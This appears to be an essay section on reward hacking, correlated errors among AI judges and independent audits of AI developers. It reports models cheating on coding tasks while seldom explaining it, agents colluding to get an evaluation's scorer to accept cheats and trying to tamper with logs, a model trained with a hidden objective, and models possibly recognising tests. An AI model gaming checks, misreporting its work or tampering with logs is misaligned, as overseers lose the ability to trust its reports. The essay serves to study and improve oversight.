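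METR could not have solved this problem by asking the model which results to exclude, at least if the model behaved as it did in Ozer and Nti's study. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict in only 18 per cent of its cheating attempts, so an evaluator who relied on its reports would have counted most of the cheating as success.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found about agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026. The agents devised a universal cheat within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

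### Whose standard found the fault?

These results seem to refute the claim that a system cannot detect its own proxy failure. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the models' reasoning recognised the conflict in 454 of 467 cheating attempts, without anyone asking them to look for one.

A defender of the claim could reply that the score did not reveal the fault in any of these cases. Ozer and Nti's models had a specification, the model that Beigi and colleagues trained had a problem statement, and OpenAI's model had the user's instructions and a second reward for comparing its answer with them. On this view, the fault could be detected only because people had given each system a standard from outside.

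The reply is right about the score, and on this evidence the information argument still holds for any system that has nothing else to go on. But under the reply, everything a system has learned from other people counts as an outside standard. By that reasoning, the Hanoi officials needed outside help to see what was wrong with rat farming, because someone had once taught them that rats spread plague. Almost nobody could then find a fault in their own objective without help, and the claim would no longer help anyone decide whether a particular system needs an auditor. That decision depends more on whether the system has the standard available when it acts. In most of these cases it did, which counts against the view that the standard has to belong to somebody else.

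These results still don't justify leaving the system to correct itself. The models that recognised the conflict cheated anyway, much as we would expect from the motive argument, and most of their reports didn't explain the cheating clearly. OpenAI needed a stronger evaluator to discover that the answers were getting worse. The purpose was also unusually easy to find in all three experiments, because someone had written it down and given it to the model. Recognising that a program breaks its specification is much easier than recognising that the specification itself would harm the people it is meant to help.

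### Testing for more than phrases

A model might also write "this feels like cheating" without knowing much about the user's purpose. It may have learned to use such words from people, who often use them when they describe tampering with tests. Ozer and Nti think the models probably learned their excuses from human text. A model's statements about cheating in general are also a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but then cheated in 86 per cent of the programming attempts.

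To test whether a model knows what users want or has only learned phrases, researchers could give it pairs of tasks in which the same act is a hack in one and what the user wants in the other. Suppose two users each have a program that fails a test. In one case the program is wrong, and in the other the test contains a typo that the user wants corrected. The researchers show the model a solution that edits the test and ask whether it does what the user wants, without using words such as "cheat". The model gets a point only if it is right about both cases, so one that calls every edited test cheating would score zero, and one that guesses would average 25 per cent. If a model scored close to 100 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of task, learned phrases would be a poor explanation.

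The researchers would then have the model do the tasks itself, with a score that rewards the wrong choice. If it had judged the cases correctly but now chose wrongly, it would be pursuing the score despite knowing the purpose. If it had misjudged the cases, it would need better information, and rewarding it for honesty would not help much.

Looking inside the model can add to this evidence, but finding the relevant information there does not show that the model uses it. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on a coding model's internal states and simple features of its finished files. Given one honest attempt at a problem and one that used a shortcut, the monitor gave the shortcut the higher score 99.7 per cent of the time, averaged across problems. But another AI model had labelled most of the training examples, so the result shows that a monitor can learn to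 recognise shortcuts from this material, not that the coding model uses the information.

Altering the internal states is a stronger test. Beigi and colleagues identified three patterns of activity, associated with recognising wrong solutions, predicting the tests' verdict and explaining exploits. Removing all three lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61 to 59 per cent. This suggests the patterns affect the model's behaviour as well as its choice of words. However, the researchers found the patterns using the model's own answers, so the patterns may partly reflect how the model talks. Removing them also increased ordinary failures.

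In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show another way such an experiment could mislead. They used everyday stories, none of which involved hacking, to find a pattern that represents a task going badly. Weakening it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but weakening it further made the model interpret failing tests as passing. A model in that state might stop cheating only because it no longer detected a problem, so researchers would need to check that it could still read its test results correctly.

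A harder version of the paired tasks would leave the purpose unstated. Researchers could ask a model to reduce a hospital's recorded waiting times and let it reclassify stretchers in hallways as beds. In the matching case, the hospital would have opened a new ward and forgotten to register its beds. The request would not mention patients' welfare, so the model would have to work out why anyone wanted shorter waits.

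## Do other judges make the same mistakes?

Ozer and Nti accepted a finding about a model's cheating only if two AI judges agreed on it. Developers often require this kind of agreement, hoping that one judge will catch what another misses. But a second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of failures, and a failure gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, which is 1 per cent. Often the misses are related, because a failure that is hard for one checker to spot is hard for the other too. Let p be the share of failures that each checker misses. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same failures. The share that both miss is

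p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both checkers miss the same error is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent. The second checker then catches only 36 per cent of what the first one missed, instead of the 90 per cent it would catch if their misses were independent.

Adding more checkers hardly helps if they all miss the same failures. For example, if no checker can detect 6.25 per cent of failures, and each independently misses 4 per cent of the rest, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.6.

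| Number of checkers | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.26% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 6.25% |

The blind spot matters even more when a system searches for plans that pass. If it tries 20 bad plans on three independent checkers, the chance that at least one plan gets past all three is about 2 per cent. If the checkers share the blind spot, the chance is about 73 per cent.

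Researchers often describe a panel by its *effective number* of judges, which is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. This is how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. At a correlation of 0.6, it can never exceed 1.7, however many judges join the panel.

### Early experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent the overoptimisation of reward models by using several at once. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set part of each model's starting point and the order of the data. Their most cautious method gave each answer the lowest of the five scores, so an answer could score too highly only if all five models overrated it.

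When the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and the reward models picked one, this method prevented the usual decline in the gold score. Averaging the five scores did not always prevent it, because one model that scores an answer too highly can raise the average. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious method also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

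In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons, chosen at random. Their results therefore don't show what happens when the people labeling the comparisons share a bias.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that the differences between reward models were more useful when the models had used different random seeds from the start of pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. But some hacks still worked on every model in the group because all the models made similar errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later designs, including averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions and combining specialised models.

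A year later, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one model as both author and judge in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. In each of five rounds, GPT-3.5 scored a college application essay against a rubric, suggested improvements and rewrote the essay. The judge ended up scoring the essays much higher than people who used the same rubric, and the people's scores fell in the last round.

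A copy of the judge that saw each essay on its own, without the earlier conversation, stayed close to the human scores, so sharing a model with the author was not enough to cause the inflation. The copy also had no influence on later drafts, so the author was not revising to raise its scores. When the original author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder in GPT-4.

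A judge can also favour its own writing without any rounds of revision. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this *self-preference* and distinguishes it from the ability to recognise one's own text, since a model could prefer its own answers without being able to identify them.

When a strong model prefers its own answer, that answer may be the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that much of the self-preference in capable models is legitimate for this reason. Harmful self-preference persists mainly on tasks that the judge itself gets wrong. Stronger models get fewer tasks wrong, but when they are wrong, they favour their own answers more strongly than weaker models do.

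### How similar the mistakes are now

Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' answers to thousands of exam-style questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored only 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama had scored 51 per cent.

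*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Both papers also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies developed them.

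Several papers measure how this affects panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how two sentences were logically related. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online products. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had judges choose the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts with what later happened.

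| Source | Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from five small open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 (arithmetic) |

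(Open-weight models are models anyone can download.) The tasks differ, so the table does not rank the panels. But in every case, the judges provide far less evidence than the same number of independent judges would.

In Kohli's test, the nine models were wrong in 9.1 per cent of the cases where they all agreed. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two checkers gives a similar figure, about 7.4 times, if each errs 8 per cent of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56.

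Hossain and colleagues got much more variety by mixing the most capable models with weaker ones, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent judges can still make a panel worse if they are often wrong. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68 per cent.

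Voting can also discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A developer who wanted to use the best model instead would need some trusted answers to identify it.

### Judges that pass failed work

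Access to trusted outcomes might also help a judge avoid mistakes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested this on AI agents that handled customer-service requests. An automatic check of the final database showed whether each agent had succeeded. The judge saw only a transcript of what the agent did and said.

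The researchers started with a general marking rubric and had a model revise it repeatedly, showing it cases the judge had got wrong along with the true outcomes. They then tested the final rubric on new cases, again without showing the judge the database. In one case, the agent told the customer the booking was successful even though the booking tool had reported that the payment didn't add up. The judge passed this with the general rubric but failed it with the revised one.

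In the customer-service test, the judge passed nine of 52 failed attempts with the general rubric and six with the revised one. The paper describes this drop as roughly half, but it is a third. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and with either rubric the judge recognised only two of the ten successes. On a shopping task, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. One small 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge, so a stronger or separate judge might do better.

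Giving a judge access to outcomes can also backfire. When Quinn and colleagues kept the general rubric and added four examples with their true outcomes, the judge passed 17 of the 52 failures. The examples gave the judge outcomes from past cases, but not the outcome of the case it was judging. The database check would have caught all 52, but in a live system, checking directly can be expensive or harmful, for instance if it means actually issuing a refund.

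### Are people far enough outside?

People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, which would make three of them equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. The comparison is encouraging because forecasts can be checked against what happened, although the human figures come from earlier research.

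Kohli estimates that ten people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent judgements, depending on the dataset. But in that study, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If most people share a bias, the biased answer counts as correct, so the study can't show whether people have the same blind spots.

Human judges make at least some of the same mistakes as AI judges. Goel and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour long answers and options in certain positions, and that researchers sometimes find the same biases in human raters. They also cite evidence that recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own. A rater might also reward an answer because it agrees with her or is persuasive, but these findings don't show how often that happens.

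Even a moderate bias of this kind could do a lot of harm under optimisation. In an invented example, a rater misses 60 per cent of errors in answers that support her beliefs and 10 per cent in other answers. If one wrong answer in ten supports her beliefs, she misses 15 per cent of errors overall. A developer then trains a model on her ratings until eight in ten of its wrong answers support her beliefs. She now misses 50 per cent, although her judgement hasn't changed. A second rater with the same beliefs would miss many of the same errors, but one who disagreed with her might catch them.

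### Which differences matter

Changing only a judge's random seed does the least to make its mistakes different. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding a judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed raised the panel's effective number by 0.11. The evidence is mixed on whether choosing another company's model helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found only a small difference, 0.44 against 0.39.

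Nobody has established why leading models make such similar errors. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but these studies did not isolate its effect. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one kind of reinforcement learning was responsible by applying it to three small models. The models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this training alone did not reproduce the pattern.

In the essay experiment, the same model gave inflated scores in one role and reasonable ones in another. This suggests that what a judge sees, and whether anyone is optimising for its approval, can matter more than which model it is. Kentucky's federal test had a similar advantage, since schools gained nothing by doing well on it. Giving judges access to outcomes helps most directly, because whether a booking failed doesn't depend on how convincing they find the agent's account.

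An average correlation is not enough to choose a second judge. In one of Hossain and colleagues' controlled tests, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but the panel's majority decisions became less reliable because the errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges. Most of these studies also used answers that no system had optimised to satisfy the judges.

A better measurement would start with, for example, 1,000 failures confirmed by an independent record of outcomes. If the first judge misses 100 of them, researchers would count how many of those 100 the second judge also misses. A second judge that misses 10 per cent of failures overall would miss about 10 of the 100 if its errors were independent of the first judge's, and 64 if the two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.6.

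Researchers could run this test with several second judges, each differing from the first in one respect, such as its training data, what it can see, or whether anyone gains from its approval. Some of these judges should be people, since none of these studies reports how often people and AI judges miss the same failures. The researchers would then train a system to satisfy the first judge and repeat the count on the failures that system produces. If a second judge's misses rose from 10 in 100 to 60 in 100, it would have been independent of the first only while nobody was optimising for the first judge's approval.

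## What makes an audit truthful and effective?

Two auditors may miss the same fault, but an auditor can also see a fault and not report it. She has most reason to do so when the people she audits choose and pay her, which is how most auditing works. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

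### Who pays the auditor

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules seemed strict, since an auditor who filed false reports could lose her certificate and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

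Many auditors seemed to be skipping some of the measurements, judging by what they charged. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors known for leniency could also expect more customers. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality.

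Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no say over her fee.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits *back-checks*.
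- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system, which allowed the researchers to compare the two. (Three of the four figures are arithmetic from the paper's estimates, so they are approximate.)

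| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 under the new one.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of their readings lay between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. The auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the back-checks showed 59 per cent. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up figures to show plants as compliant without attracting attention.

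The new system seems to have changed how auditors reported, not just attracted more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This evidence is a little weaker than the headline result. When the researchers compared each firm with itself and also used back-checks to allow for real differences in pollution, the effect was about three quarters as large and no longer statistically significant.

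About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

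The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters. These were the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. Truthful reports therefore changed behaviour mostly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

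### Which change made the difference?

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They doubt that any one change would have had much effect alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor work, even with back-checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings, a randomly chosen auditor would have to skip them. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings.

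The accuracy bonus began at the start of the new system's second year, and reported pollution under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the same time. The bonus may have caused the jump, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed that season could have caused it instead.

The bonus alone can't explain why auditors did the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking readings cost about 26,000 rupees. The gap between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees, so an auditor who cared only about the profit from one audit would still have been 8,500 rupees better off inventing the figures. Reporting had also improved in the first year, when there was no bonus. The auditors may have feared losing their certificates or their place in a well-paid scheme.

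The back-checks are a practical answer to Power's worry that every auditor needs another auditor. The colleges never audited these plants themselves, so they had no customers to please. Checking one reading in five was enough to eliminate most of the false reporting. The improvement may not last, since the trial ran for only two years and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

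Nobody in the trial asked whether the legal limits were right. An auditor could truthfully report that a plant met every limit even if it also released a pollutant the rules didn't mention. Getting the regulator honest reports on compliance was a considerable achievement, but the reform wouldn't have exposed a badly chosen objective.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor with no reason to lie can still miss a fault because she can't look in the right place. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by planting an objective in a language model and asking four teams, who knew nothing about it, to investigate.

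To plant the objective, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim to do whatever it believed reward models would like.

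Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into behaviour that gave clues to its objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective. Because only one team had such limited access, the game can't separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. The teams also had an advantage over most auditors, because somebody had deliberately made their model faulty.

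In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain why it may not be enough to audit a model only by asking it questions. An auditor who has the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harm, look for the internal causes of a behaviour, and retrain the model to see what it is capable of. Documents about how the developers built the model can help her decide where to start.

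METR has asked for still more access for its own work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October 2026 that outside investigators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the code a company uses to train its models.

Access is of limited use without time. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It had so much to read that it gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered far less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Automated auditors can read all the material, but someone still has to check their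 reports.

The audited party may also know when the auditor is coming. Gujarat's plants agreed the dates of audits in advance, so they could run their filters on those days and switch them off afterwards. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even if it doesn't, the test may reveal little about ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

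### METR's access to Anthropic

Until autumn 2026, AI developers usually invited outside evaluators to do limited work. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a matching pledge on 12 September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

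Anthropic's programme started first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of model design.

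METR may publish its findings without asking permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR may then say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic sorts them into three levels, and those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the system to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't refuse its examiners.

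METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and it illustrates both the value and the limits of this access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But for this assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, which is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

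Anthropic's reason is plausible, and METR was able to tell readers that the removals had happened and where they affected its conclusions. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR itself writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. In Gujarat, the colleges could go back to the same chimney and measure again. A second team with the same access and no stake in the result could provide a comparable safeguard by reviewing a random sample of METR's judgements and publishing only how often it agreed, which would not reveal any secrets.

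### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. Around the start of October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

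Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

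OpenAI rejected this account. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

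The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and the researchers' account of its reasons is based on conversations that nobody else has described. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them. But even if OpenAI acted properly, its remaining employees may have concluded that talking to evaluators is risky. The three researchers warned of this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and Balesni later wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. An evaluator at a company like the one Argyris described would want to meet the employees who already knew the product was a failure.

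### What OpenAI then agreed to

After the dismissals, OpenAI announced that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details "in the coming weeks", as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. On 16 November it named four organisations that specialise in studying AI systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably, as the blogger thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

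Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while in use at OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within the agreed scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

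Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

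OpenAI replied that there are no accepted standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo has some protection, since OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms could still discourage the employees Apollo most needs to hear from, because someone who wants to report a problem quietly would first have to let OpenAI know that she was talking to Apollo.

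OpenAI has therefore kept its October promise to announce contracts, but it hasn't yet given outsiders the access that Altman promised in September. It acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

### Objectives, publication and consequences

The table compares what these outsiders examine and what they can publish.

| Arrangement | What the outsider examines | What the outsider may publish |
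|---|---|---|
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | Pollution compared with legal limits | Nothing directly, but the regulator receives the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its conclusions without permission, with some evidence removed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited questions | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about covert behaviour | Two reports, with limits on evidence from employees |
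| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Findings, except those about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings and lessons as the work progresses |

Most of this work tests whether a developer's claims are true. For example, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed whether Anthropic had clearly explained the evidence for its main claims, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the conclusion. This can expose a weak argument, but the developer decides which claims to make. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI likewise describes outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards.

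Some of the newer work comes closer to questioning an objective. If Apollo found that training had rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, it would have found a fault in the proxy that OpenAI was optimising. Transluce can ask whether OpenAI's tests leave out something important, which is one of Ulrich's boundary questions applied to a laboratory. METR's study of how fast AI is accelerating research also goes beyond checking compliance, since no rule sets a limit on that speed. But the contracts don't include judging whether a company should pursue its goals at all. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessors will even check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

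The hardest condition to meet is that a bad finding leads to some change. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its power, and pollution fell most where it was likely to do so. Outside evaluators of AI developers have no such authority behind them. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing and repair before a release. But the developer decides whether to repair the model or postpone the release.

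Publicity can put pressure on a developer. Boise State Public Radio reports that a recent report on AI speeding up Anthropic's work, apparently METR's, led to concern about AI systems building more powerful successors. Courts may also add pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the agreement, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. A court can compel a company to change, but it usually acts after the harm has occurred.

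Some researchers have proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell the public how thorough an audit was. It runs from an examination of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. Such a scale would help readers distinguish a six-week audit from one with long-term access. It would also give developers a grade to aim for, so graders would need to keep some checks unpredictable.

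### Who funds the evaluators?

In Gujarat, the most obvious source of dishonesty was that the plant paid its auditor. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. That rules out the clearest conflicts of interest, but someone still has to pay the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

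Much of the current money comes from philanthropy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that many of them grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI destroying humanity. He also finds that people move between the organisations and the companies they evaluate. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that others have attacked evaluators for their ties to the movement.

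These ties create a different problem from the one in Gujarat, where a plant's auditor had a reason to hide pollution. An evaluator whose donors fear catastrophe has, if anything, a reason to report danger. The greater risk is that evaluators with similar training and donors will look for the same dangers and all overlook others, as judges with correlated errors do. For instance, they might carefully examine whether a model could escape human control but pay much less attention to whether it treats job applicants fairly. Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist, but they aren't evidence that a particular finding is wrong. Evaluators from outside these networks could test for this problem by examining the same systems and seeing whether they find different faults.

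Public money wouldn't guarantee independence either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at a US government centre for AI standards had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent part of the Commerce Department. If that office wants a particular result, the centre's staff may feel some of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors felt from the plants.

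Following the model of the Gujarat reform, developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could choose the evaluators, set their fees and arrange back-checks. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can do this work and they need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipate a similar difficulty with financial auditors, who take time to learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time. Longer assignments would also give auditors more time to become close to the people they audit, which makes back-checks more important.
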